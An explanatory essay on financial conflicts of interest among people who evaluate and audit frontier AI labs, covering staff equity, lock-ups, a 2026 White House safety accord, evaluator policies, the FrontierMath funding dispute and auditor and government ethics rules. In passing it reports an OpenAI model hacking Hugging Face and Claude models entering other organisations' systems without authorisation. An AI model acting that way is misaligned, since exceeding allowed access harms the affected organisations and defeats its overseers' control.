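# Financial conflicts of interest among AI lab staff, evaluators and safety auditors

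## The people who judge AI safety and their financial stakes

A person has a financial conflict of interest when a judgement they should make impartially could also gain or lose them money. Accountants, doctors and legislators have had rules on such conflicts for decades. Far fewer rules exist for the people who judge the safety of frontier AI systems, the most capable models, which companies known as labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop. Many of these people own shares in the lab whose model they test, or work for a firm that the lab pays. Some learn about dangerous flaws weeks before outsiders do.

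The financial stakes of people who judge AI safety became a more urgent issue in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November, after SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, had listed its own. Six companies also promised the White House that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Their agreement does not specify what these auditors may own or earn.

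### Who decides what, and for what pay

Safety researchers inside the labs do much of the testing of AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or breaking into computer networks, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving users. They seldom decide whether a model is released, but they choose which tests to run and how thorough to be, and they write the conclusion that executives read, which might be "we found no significant risk" or "we could not rule it out". Labs pay them a salary plus equity (ownership in the company in any form). Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, gives base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers at Anthropic. For many of the company's more than 2,500 employees, the equity may turn out to be worth far more than the salary.

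Executives decide when testing ends and whether the model ships. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites reporting by The New York Times that OpenAI staff's worries about a model's cybersecurity went unheeded for months before an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to the reporting, company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. The account doesn't link the rush to anyone's shares, but it does show how much control executives have over the conditions under which everyone else tests.

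Equity usually makes up most of a founder's wealth. Fore puts the fortune of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at $15.5 billion. Amodei and the six other co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge reduces what they would personally lose from a bad safety finding, but the amount their chosen causes receive still depends on the share price.

Contract evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit in California, and Apollo Research, based in London, are outside groups that test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, often before release and under an agreement with the developer. They decide what counts as evidence of danger and how strongly to word their findings, and the developer decides how to respond. Their money comes from fees, charitable grants or both. An evaluator who used to work at a lab may also still hold shares in it.

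An auditor's task is broader than an evaluator's, which is to test a system. The auditor checks a company's safety claims and practices against a standard and reports a conclusion. An audit can cover how the company protects its models from theft, how its staff use unreleased systems and how it makes release decisions. One person or firm, the lead auditor, is responsible for the scope, the conclusions and the report. In most kinds of auditing, the audited company pays the auditor.

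Government testers earn the same public salary whatever they find, but they may own shares privately or hope for a job at a lab later. Their power in the United States is limited for now. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of certain frontier models before release.

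Board safety committees, made up of company directors, are the most senior reviewers. They rely on other people's reports instead of running tests, and can press management to fix a problem or hold a model back. American listed companies commonly pay directors in both cash and shares, so a director on a safety committee may have a larger financial stake in a favorable report than the researcher who wrote it.

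Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint members of the company's board. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a profile from a marketplace for shares in private companies, describes the trust's five members as financially disinterested, meaning that they are not supposed to gain when the share price rises. Anthropic accepts this principle for the trustees but does not apply it to the staff who test its models.

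### Shares, options and when people can sell

Someone who owns shares in a company gains or loses in proportion to the share price. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed in advance, and its value moves by a larger percentage than the share's. Suppose an employee has an option to buy for $75 a share that trades at $83. Using the option now and selling the share would bring in $8. If the share price falls 5%, to $78.85, that gain shrinks to $3.85, a drop of more than half. Two people at the same lab can therefore hold equity of equal value but stand to gain or lose very different amounts when news moves the share price.

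Equity usually vests, meaning that employees come to own it in instalments, commonly over four years. A researcher promised 2,500 shares a year owns none on the first day but has good reason to care about the share price for all four years. Vesting also ties employees to the company independently of market movements, because anyone who quits in protest or is dismissed usually forfeits any unvested equity.

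Before a company goes public, staff who want to sell their shares must find a private buyer, normally with the company's permission. Some Anthropic employees sold part of their holdings to investors this way, according to the news report *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Such sales are occasional, and the public seldom sees the price. An initial public offering (IPO) replaces them with a market that is open every working day.

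Insiders still have to wait to sell after a listing, because an agreement called a lock-up bars staff and early investors from selling for a set time, traditionally about six months. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic, while preparing its offering, was considering longer lock-ups than usual and a plan to let existing holders sell some stock in the offering itself. Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before it sells shares to the American public, to the regulator on 26 October. An amendment on 10 November listed the earliest dates on which holders might resell restricted shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026)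 reported that insiders had billions of shares locked up after the first trades.

A lock-up stops insiders from selling their shares because of an alarming test result, but it also stops conscientious insiders from selling so that they can judge the model without a financial stake. Bad news would hurt holders less once the lock-up ends and they have had a chance to sell. Holders who influence when a finding is released therefore have a financial reason to delay a bad one until after that date.

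People can also own part of a lab indirectly. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, according to Augment, and Google's stake is large enough that changes in its value show up in Google's profits. Anyone who owns shares in Amazon or in Google's parent company, Alphabet, or a broad fund that contains them, therefore owns a little of Anthropic. Alphabet gains from Anthropic's success as an investor but loses from it as a competitor, so it isn't obvious whether its shareholders benefit overall. A government tester with an ordinary pension fund probably has some exposure to most of the labs at once. Any conflict-of-interest rule has to specify whether such a small exposure counts.

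### Owning, trading and payment

Discussions of conflicts in AI safety tend to run together three problems that have different causes.

Owning stock in an AI lab is a problem even for someone who never sells a share. An evaluator who holds Anthropic stock might find that a new Claude model can break into well-defended networks. If the finding becomes public and alarms investors, the evaluator loses money by having reported it. The incentive to play down such findings may be weak and easy to resist, but it is present in each small choice about whether to run one more test or how to phrase a summary.

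An evaluator who owns no shares could also profit from the flaw. If they learned of it on Monday and knew the report was due on Friday, they could borrow Anthropic shares, sell them, and buy them back at a lower price after the news. This is called short selling, and it gives the evaluator a reason to make the finding look as bad as possible, the opposite of a shareholder's incentive. The evaluator would be using inside information, meaning non-public facts that a reasonable investor would consider important, and US law restricts trading on it. Insiders who need to sell for ordinary reasons can protect themselves with a preset trading plan, which fixes a schedule of sales in advance. Anthropic's listing widened the problem, because anyone with a brokerage account can now bet for or against the company within minutes of reading a test result.

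The third problem is that the company being evaluated is the evaluator's customer, which creates a conflict even if the evaluator holds no investments and never trades. The company chooses the firm, agrees the scope, pays the fee and may choose a different firm next year. Avani Desai, whose company Schellman carries out such assessments, gives the example of a developer hiring a firm to evaluate safety controls that the firm helped design (Desai 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). The firm's staff would be judging their own work for a client they would like to keep.

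Fixing one of these conflicts can leave the others in place. If evaluators sell their shares in a lab, the lab still pays their employer. Having a foundation pay the fees instead would not stop an evaluator from trading on a result before it is published.

### What a bad finding costs the person who makes it

Evaluators who own shares in a lab can lose money by reporting a damaging finding. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, so an evaluator with 10,000 of them would hold $830,000 in stock. If the evaluator reported a finding that cut the price by 5%, the loss would be $41,500. But investors often ignore such findings. If there were only a 20% chance that the price would react, the expected loss would be $8,300. For an executive with a million shares, it would be 100 times as large.

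| | Evaluator | Executive |
|---|---|---|
| Shares held | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Value at $83 a share | $830,000 | $83 million |
| Loss if the price falls 5% | $41,500 | $4.15 million |
| Expected loss at a 20% chance of that fall | $8,300 | $830,000 |

The 5% and 20% figures are illustrative, but a safety finding could plausibly move the price. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" (cited in Duball). Another finding of that kind would bear directly on a risk already disclosed to investors.

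At the engineering salaries above, $8,300 is between 2% and 3% of a year's base pay. Few people would hide a serious danger for that amount, though it might influence a close decision about wording. The executive decides on the release, and the executive's $830,000 is at least two years of the same base pay.

A 1% chance that the shares become worthless also has an expected cost of $8,300 to the evaluator, so a rare, drastic outcome can weigh as much as a common, mild one. Anthropic appears to have considered this case, since it reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate, whom Fore quotes from an anonymous workplace forum, admitted answering that they would not be happy. Amodei has reportedly voiced concern that such large financial incentives make it harder to keep people who care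 about the mission. An interview question is a weak safeguard because candidates can guess which answer the company wants, but asking it suggests that the company thinks equity can affect its staff.

Ordinary market swings are much larger than all of these figures. Anthropic's amended filing had proposed a price of $70 to $78, according to EconoTimes. MarketWatch reported that the shares then sold at $83, opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and closed at $88.30 on Friday 20 November. Between the first trade and that close, the evaluator's 10,000 shares lost $232,000 on paper, about 28 times the expected cost of the bad finding. The $8,300 is still an incentive because, unlike the market swings, it depends on what the evaluator writes. The swings also make a biased judgement harder to detect afterwards, because people can't easily tell what the price would have been without it.

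The calculation omits the financial risk of playing down a flaw. The flaw may surface later and lower the share price more than an early warning would have, so a long-term shareholder has some reason to want it disclosed. How much this offsets the $8,300 depends on when the shareholder can sell.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia took part. By December official statements listed SpaceX in xAI's place. The document runs to two pages, one of them for signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four commitments, under which each company is to do the following:

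1. Run "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also keep models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways".
2. Empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
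3. "Partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. Designate an "independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and see that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories set no dates in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that followed in December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any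 work. The arrangement is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcement, as Duball noted at the signing.

Desai objects that the Accord calls for independent assessments without saying who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also asks for rules, arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from rivals who undercut them.

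Both critics sell audits. Schellman provides the kind of accredited assurance that Desai recommends, and strict entry requirements would benefit established firms. Readers therefore have good reason to be cautious about the critics' remedies. Desai's include minimum qualifications, independent quality review, accreditation where appropriate and disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins. These financial interests don't affect whether the critics' complaint about the text is true, which anyone can check against the wording.

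The commitments use the word "independent" for the auditor, the assessment and the board committee but never define it. They don't limit shareholdings, set rules about fees or require a gap between working for a company and auditing it. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" lets the company choose between two quite different services. The auditor or evaluator checks whether the controls operate "as intended", which in practice means as the company intended, so an auditor could truthfully answer yes even if the controls were far too weak.

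The gap may close. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to Mascellino, and the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the agreement was a start. But under the December timetable, each company is to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards for technical controls are due, and there is no deadline for defining independence. For now, each company decides whether a lead auditor who owns 10,000 of its shares counts as independent.

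## The case for disclosure and recusal

The mildest remedy for a financial conflict lets evaluators keep their shares if they tell people about the holding (disclosure) and stay out of decisions that could change its value (recusal). Universities already run much of their research this way. Under MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy*, researchers report certain financial interests, and the university decides whether a conflict exists and what to do about it. Researchers can often keep the investment and continue the research under conditions meant to limit bias. MIT requires researchers to end some conflicts, but it doesn't treat having one as a sign of wrongdoing.

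### Why a declared interest might be enough

The field is so young that the obvious place to learn how to test a frontier model is a lab, and labs pay partly in equity. A rule barring shareholders would therefore exclude people who know where a company's tests are weak and which of its assurances need checking. The University of Waterloo's *Conflict of interest guidelines for applications undergoing merit or ethical review* describe the same trade-off in academic work, where someone with an apparent conflict can bring valuable expertise.

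Disclosure also lets readers correct for bias, which can mean trusting a report less or more. Suppose that one model in five has a dangerous flaw. An impartial evaluator writes a reassuring report on 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, while an evaluator who owns shares in the lab does so for 95% and 40%. After a reassuring report, a reader should put the chance of a flaw at about 5% if the evaluator was impartial and almost 10% if the evaluator owned shares. An alarming report is more convincing from the shareholder, who had a reason not to write it. It raises the chance of a flaw to 75%, compared with 67% for one from the impartial evaluator.

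These invented figures make disclosure look more useful than it is, because the reader knows exactly how biased the shareholder is. A real declaration gives at most the size of a holding, and the reader has to guess how it affected the report. People may guess badly, a possibility that experiments on disclosure have tested. Disclosure also doesn't correct the shareholder's mistakes. The shareholder in the example misses 40% of dangerous models instead of 20%, and a well-informed reader will trust the reassuring reports less but still won't know which models are dangerous.

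Recusal addresses this by giving the test to someone else, and it is less restrictive than excluding the shareholder from every test. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. A METR employee who owned Anthropic shares and stepped aside only from Anthropic's assessment could still work on the other four.

The advantage of recusal over exclusion depends on how broadly the rule applies. An Alphabet shareholder also has an indirect stake in Anthropic, and so might have to step aside from two of the five. An Anthropic shareholder might profit from a harsh report on OpenAI, a direct rival. If the rule covered rivals too, that shareholder would have almost nothing left to test, and recusal would amount to exclusion.

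### Apollo Research's four rules

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out four rules on conflicts, drawn from a longer internal policy.

Apollo doesn't accept work if the pay depends on the result. A lab therefore can't offer a bonus for a clean report or withhold the fee after a bad one, though it can still switch firms. Apollo generally wants the organisations that commission its work to pay a fair market price, at least until the field has matured enough for other arrangements to look promising.

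Under its second rule, Apollo refuses miscellaneous grants and investments outside those contracts from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Without this rule, a lab could pay an ordinary fee for the test and add a generous research grant, then decline to renew the grant after an unwelcome finding. Including expected clients matters because a lab could otherwise give the grant a year before the first test. The wording does not make clear whether free use of a lab's models would count as a grant.

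The third rule requires anyone whom Apollo considers to have a financial interest in an organisation to step aside from evaluations of that organisation. The published rules don't forbid staff to own shares in the organisations Apollo evaluates, and they set no minimum size for an interest. An engineer with 10,000 Anthropic shares plainly has one, but it's unclear whether the rule covers an engineer with a broad index fund, some unvested options or a spouse who works at the lab. Apollo also doesn't promise to publish its staff's interests or its recusals. Readers of an Apollo report can't tell whether anyone stepped aside, or whether a team member had a holding that Apollo thought too small to matter, so they can't make the kind of correction described above.

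Apollo could fill some of these gaps with a rule like the one at Berkeley Lab, an American government research laboratory. Berkeley Lab's *Conflict of Interest in Research* covers joint research agreements and work for outside sponsors. Employees may not have a substantial role in negotiating, approving or carrying out such an agreement if they or a near relative have a significant financial interest in an organisation with a substantial stake in it. Giving advice counts as a role. A contracting officer at the Department of Energy, rather than the employee's own manager, must approve any exception in advance. Apollo mentions only the evaluation itself, so it is unclear whether a shareholder could negotiate the contract or comment on a draft.

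Apollo's last rule is to turn down work that would lead to its research being misrepresented. This gives staff a reason to refuse a client that wants to publish only the flattering findings from a report. The rule is hard to apply in advance, though, because clients seldom disclose such plans when they sign a contract. Apollo also redacts sensitive information from its publications, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether something was left out for security or to suit the client.

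### How other organisations handle conflicts

METR relies more on disclosure. It commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing any that remain in its reports on companies. Readers therefore learn about a conflict when they need to know about it, which Apollo's published rules don't guarantee. METR also takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. The restriction on employee donations has become more important since Anthropic's listing, because the company's staff now have far more to give away. As worded, it doesn't cover former employees. METR does use large amounts of free model access from the companies, and says so publicly.

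Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, made narrower promises after a dispute over one of its tests. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, it committed to telling contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publishing the same information.

The AI news outlet Transformer combines disclosure and recusal with a ban on ownership. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from covering that company directly. The reporter may write about its competitors, but the article must mention the conflict. Transformer's staff may not own individual stocks in companies it covers, bet on their price movements or hold AI funds, though they may own broader index funds.

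The table compares these short public statements. Apollo and METR also have longer policies.

| | Staff holdings | Disclosure | Recusal | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | No published ban | No promise to publish interests | From the specific evaluation | Market-rate fees that don't depend on results; no other grants or investments from clients |
| METR | Reduces conflicts where possible | Remaining conflicts appear in its reports on companies | No specific rule in its summary | No money from AI companies; accepts free model access |
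| Epoch AI | Outside its FrontierMath promises | Sponsors and data access | Outside its FrontierMath promises | Accepts commissions from labs |
| Transformer | No individual stocks in covered companies and no AI funds | Conflicts appear in articles on competitors and the industry | From direct coverage of the company | Pays its own travel costs for corporate events |

Transformer, the newsroom, has the strictest rule on shares, even though its reporters don't decide whether a model is dangerous. One likely reason is that few journalists own shares in a lab when they join, so Transformer gives up little by banning them.

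Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should have to disclose their financial relationships, but that disclosure alone isn't enough. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. The paper's many contributors include staff of Apollo, METR and Epoch, though contributors don't necessarily endorse every proposal.

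### What earlier disclosure would have changed at FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI systems. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, a record. The same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of the FrontierMath paper, which was the first public sign of the connection. A contractor on the project then complained on the forum LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors had known nothing about it.

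Epoch AI then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owned them and could see the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's model on the set and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written agreement to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch later clarified that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but needed OpenAI's permission to name the company in public. Epoch asked for permission before the November launch and received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. OpenAI therefore controlled when the public learned of the conflict. An evaluator that promises disclosure needs to secure the right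 to disclose before it signs the contract.

Earlier disclosure would have helped the mathematicians most. Some of them might have refused to write problems for OpenAI or asked for more money, but by the time they found out, OpenAI already had their work. Earlier disclosure would also have corrected a common belief that no AI company could see the problems. Readers could then have treated o3's score as a result that Epoch had not yet checked, reported by the company that owned the test.

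The delay may even have damaged the credibility of an honest result. Epoch's lead mathematician, commenting on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, believed the score was legitimate but couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. Meanwhile, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, told Fortune that OpenAI's presentation had been "manipulative and disgraceful".

But even with a prompt announcement, OpenAI would still have had the problems. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on them, but the agreement was only verbal, and one contributor asked how anyone could check even a written one. Commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that OpenAI could also benefit without training on the problems, by running many experimental models on them and keeping whichever design changes raised the score. Its competitors couldn't do the same. The set of 50 problems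 with hidden solutions limits this advantage, because Epoch can use it to check whether a high score holds up on answers that no developer has seen.

Disclosure wouldn't have made Epoch less dependent on OpenAI either. OpenAI later commissioned a harder set of problems. Epoch's clarification doesn't give the amount OpenAI paid, and a commenter's rough estimate from job advertisements ranged from $400,000 to $2 million. Readers would need the actual amount and Epoch's total budget to judge how much Epoch stood to lose by displeasing OpenAI.

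### When recusal fails

Recusal would not have helped with FrontierMath, because the financial interest belonged to Epoch as an organisation. No employee could have avoided the conflict by handing the work to a colleague.

Even when only one person has a conflict, a small organisation may have nobody to replace them. METR's *Updates* describe a March 2026 exercise in which one employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In October a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on a similar three-week test at OpenAI. METR lists about 25 technical staff apart from its leaders, and probably only a few of them could do this kind of work. If the best candidate owns shares in the company, METR could send someone less suitable, ignore the conflict, turn down the job or borrow someone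 from another organisation. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia for auditors that lack the necessary expertise, and the same arrangements could supply a substitute with no stake in the company.

Secrecy makes it harder to find out who should step aside. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which can apply to METR's relationships with labs as well as to technical details. Limiting who knows about a project reduces leaks, but an employee who doesn't know that METR is testing a company can't volunteer that they own its shares. Someone therefore has to compare staff holdings with confidential projects. Even asking the shareholder to step aside may reveal which company METR is testing.

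Recusal is harder for a founder or director with a stake. Suppose the head of an evaluation group owns $5 million of Anthropic stock and withdraws from the test of a new Claude model. The head still sets the salaries of the people who run the test, decides whether they get two more weeks to finish it, and chooses which projects the group takes on next year. For the recusal to work, the group would have to give those powers to someone who doesn't report to the head, such as an independent member of its board. That might work for one test, but if Anthropic accounts for half of the group's work, the head would have to give up half of the job, and selling the shares would be simpler.

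The head's colleagues also know whose money is at risk. This matters even if nobody pressures them, since a junior researcher can work out that a damning report might cost the boss $250,000 if it lowers the share price by 5%. Keeping the boss away from the drafts doesn't remove that knowledge, and publishing the holding, though it helps outside readers, makes sure that every colleague has it. An organisation could limit the problem among ordinary staff by having one compliance officer keep the list of holdings private, but readers would then lose the information they need to discount a report.

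## The case for holding no stock in the companies judged

Disclosure and recusal both let evaluators keep their shares. Supporters of a stricter rule think nobody should judge the safety of a company whose stock they own, even if they are honest and declare it openly. American financial auditors have worked under such a rule for decades, and parts of it have begun to appear in AI.

### The argument and the objections to it

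The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Owning shares in a lab gives an evaluator a reason to prefer a reassuring answer about its models.
2. That reason can influence the evaluator without their noticing.
3. Outsiders can't tell from any particular report whether it did.
4. The evaluator should therefore give up the shares, because nobody can reliably police their effect.

The obvious objection to premise 1 is that many holdings are too small to matter. An evaluator with $500 of Anthropic stock would lose $25 if a bad finding cut the price by 5%, which is too little to risk a reputation for. Supporters can accept this and still want a limit of zero because it is easy to apply. Nobody has to decide how large a holding is acceptable, or check whether a small one has tripled in value during the audit.

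Premise 2 matters because much of an evaluator's work is left to their judgment. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 2 of 20 attempts, both times after the evaluator repaired a faulty tool. Whether the evaluator reports a dangerous ability depends on whether those two attempts count. A competent evaluator could defend either choice, but one who owns shares in the company might exclude the attempts while sincerely believing that the shares had no influence. Promising to be objective doesn't prevent a bias that the evaluator is unaware of.

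But unconscious bias has many other sources. Evaluators may have friends at the lab or hope to work there. Some have spent years warning about AI and would enjoy being right. Selling the shares removes none of this, and a shareholder who worries about looking biased might even write too harsh a report to compensate. The best reply is that selling shares is a practical step. An evaluator can do it in an afternoon and a compliance officer can confirm the sale, but no such procedure exists for a friendship. The argument doesn't establish how much owning shares biases expert judgement, which is an empirical question.

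A simple calculation supports premise 3. In the earlier example, the impartial evaluator writes reassuring reports on 76% of all models and the more lenient shareholder on 84%. An outsider would need about 390 reports from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each wrote one report a month, that would take more than 30 years.

Outsiders can learn more by repeating a test than by counting reports. A second evaluator with no shares could rerun the 20 attempts and see whether the two successes were real. This works when the lab gives the second evaluator the same access and the question is how the first evaluator ran the test. It works badly for tests the first evaluator decided not to run, since there is nothing to repeat.

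The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument, because the premises don't show that selling the stock is the best remedy. An evaluation group could write down its counting rules before testing begins, or have someone without shares check every close decision. Either might be less harmful than losing a specialist who can't or won't sell. The case for a ban is much stronger for people with wide discretion and few colleagues able to check them than for an engineer who runs one well-defined test.

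### Public trust as a separate reason

Another argument for a ban applies even if no one is biased. A safety report is useful only if people believe it, and they have reason to doubt one whose author profits from good news. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, gives this reason for its own rules in *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020). It says that investors who doubt an auditor's independence will have less confidence in the audited accounts. The SEC also cites a 1984 Supreme Court opinion, *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.*, which held that accurate accounts aren't enough and that "the public must also perceive them as being accurate".

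Relying on perception is a problem because the public can trust evaluators too little or too much. People may distrust a careful evaluator over a trivial holding. They may also trust a report because its author owns no shares, without realising that the lab chose the author's employer and pays its fees. A ban on shareholding would then earn the report more confidence than it deserves. The SEC's legal test partly avoids both errors by asking what a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude.

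### The rule for American financial auditors

Rule 2-01, in the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, is the main model for a ban on holding shares. Under the rule, an accountant is not independent if they have any direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in the client at any point during the engagement. Direct interests include stocks, bonds and options, and even a single share disqualifies the accountant.

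The rule applies to the accounting firm itself, including its pension plan, and to a group that it calls covered persons. These are:

- everyone on the audit team, including specialists whom the team consults about the client;
- everyone who supervises the audit, up to the firm's chief executive, along with those who set the lead partner's pay or check the quality of the work;
- partners and managers who have done ten or more hours of other work for the client, or expect to do so regularly;
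- all other partners in the office where the lead partner mainly practises.

A covered person's spouse, "spousal equivalent" and dependents must not hold the shares either. Parents, siblings and adult children may usually own them, but the firm loses its independence if a covered person's close relative controls the client or reports owning more than 5% of its stock.

If the auditors' rule applied to AI testing, a boss who owns stock in the company being tested could no longer just step out of the test while keeping power over the people running it. The boss would have to sell the stock, or the group couldn't take the job.

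The rule allows some exceptions. Someone who inherits shares or receives them as an unsolicited gift has 30 days to dispose of them after learning of them and gaining the right to sell. An accountant taking on a new client may own its stock until just before signing the engagement letter or starting work, whichever comes first. An unwitting breach by one person doesn't disqualify a firm that corrects it promptly and has proper controls. For firms that audit more than 500 listed companies, those controls must include an automated system that tracks the investments of partners and managers. An evaluation group with 25 technical staff could track their investments in a spreadsheet.

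Strict rules can also leave a company with few auditors to choose from. In June 2026, Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, described a meeting where members of a company's audit committee complained that independence restrictions left them no choice (Ho, 2026, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*). Hohl's office is reviewing the rules but denies that it intends to weaken them. That company's difficulty probably came mostly from limits on the other services an auditor may sell to its client, since staff can sell their shares far more easily than a firm can give up a consulting business. Even fewer firms are qualified to audit AI companies, so the same complaint is likely to arise.

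### The criminal law for American officials

In the United States, section 208 of the federal criminal code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), makes it a crime for executive branch officials, including government testers, to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Advising and investigating both count as taking part. The law also counts the financial interests of an official's spouse, minor children, business partners and outside employers, and of any organisation with which the official is negotiating about a job. The rule on job negotiations matters for testers because their next employer may be a lab.

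Section 208 is a recusal rule backed by criminal penalties. An official with a million dollars in Anthropic stock may keep it by staying away from matters that affect Anthropic. Officials whose whole job concerns one industry can't do that, so they usually have to sell their stock or get a waiver. To grant a waiver, the person who appointed them must decide in writing, beforehand and after full disclosure, that the interest isn't large enough to affect their work. Members of advisory committees can get one if the government's need for them outweighs the potential conflict.

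Regulations also exempt small holdings. An official may act in a matter involving a specific company while owning up to $15,000 of its publicly traded stock, counting shares that belong to a spouse or minor children. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised that limit from $5,000. The same amendments allowed officials to act in some matters that affect a company but do not involve it as a party, with a limit of $25,000. Diversified mutual funds are exempt at any size. For sector funds, which concentrate on one industry, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* sets a limit of $50,000 across all such funds when the matter affects a company in that industry. The ethics office's rulemaking list, *Public Participation Opportunities*, has entries as recent as July 2026 and includes no plan to change these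 limits.

The small-holding exemption applies only to publicly traded stock, so it didn't cover Anthropic shares before the listing in November. Whether it covers an official now depends on the share price. An official with 150 shares had $16,725 of stock when trading opened at $111.50, which was over the limit, and $13,245 at the close of $88.30 on 20 November, which was under it. Working on a Claude test could have been a crime at the opening price and become lawful by that close without the official buying or selling a share.

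Some agencies go further and ban the holding itself. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, prohibits certain employees from owning stock in commercial banks. According to an example in the Code of Federal Regulations, an employee who breaks that rule by buying $2,000 of bank stock can't rely on the $15,000 exemption. The Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, lets junior employees who don't have to file financial disclosure reports hold up to $15,000 in a company it regulates, provided they meet certain conditions. That limit applies to the value of the interest when they acquire it. Using the value at acquisition would be a mistake for AI, because someone who joined a lab early might have acquired shares for a few thousand dollars that are now worth millions.

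### Versions of the rule in AI

The European Union has written independence rules for the scientific panel set up under its AI Act. The panel advises regulators on general-purpose AI models and can formally alert them to systemic risks. The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* gives its size as 60 experts.

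*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) bars panel members from being employed by any AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their two-year term. Members must declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including their close family's circumstances, and keep the declaration up to date. The Commission publishes the declarations and considers possible conflicts when it assigns work. A member who breaks the rules risks dismissal.

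The regulation is strict about jobs but never mentions shares. An expert with 10,000 Anthropic shares and no other tie to the company could apparently sit on the panel after declaring them, though unexercised options from a former employer might count as a contract. An earlier draft required experts to have no conflict of interest of any kind, but the final text narrowed this to independence from providers, as LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) noted.

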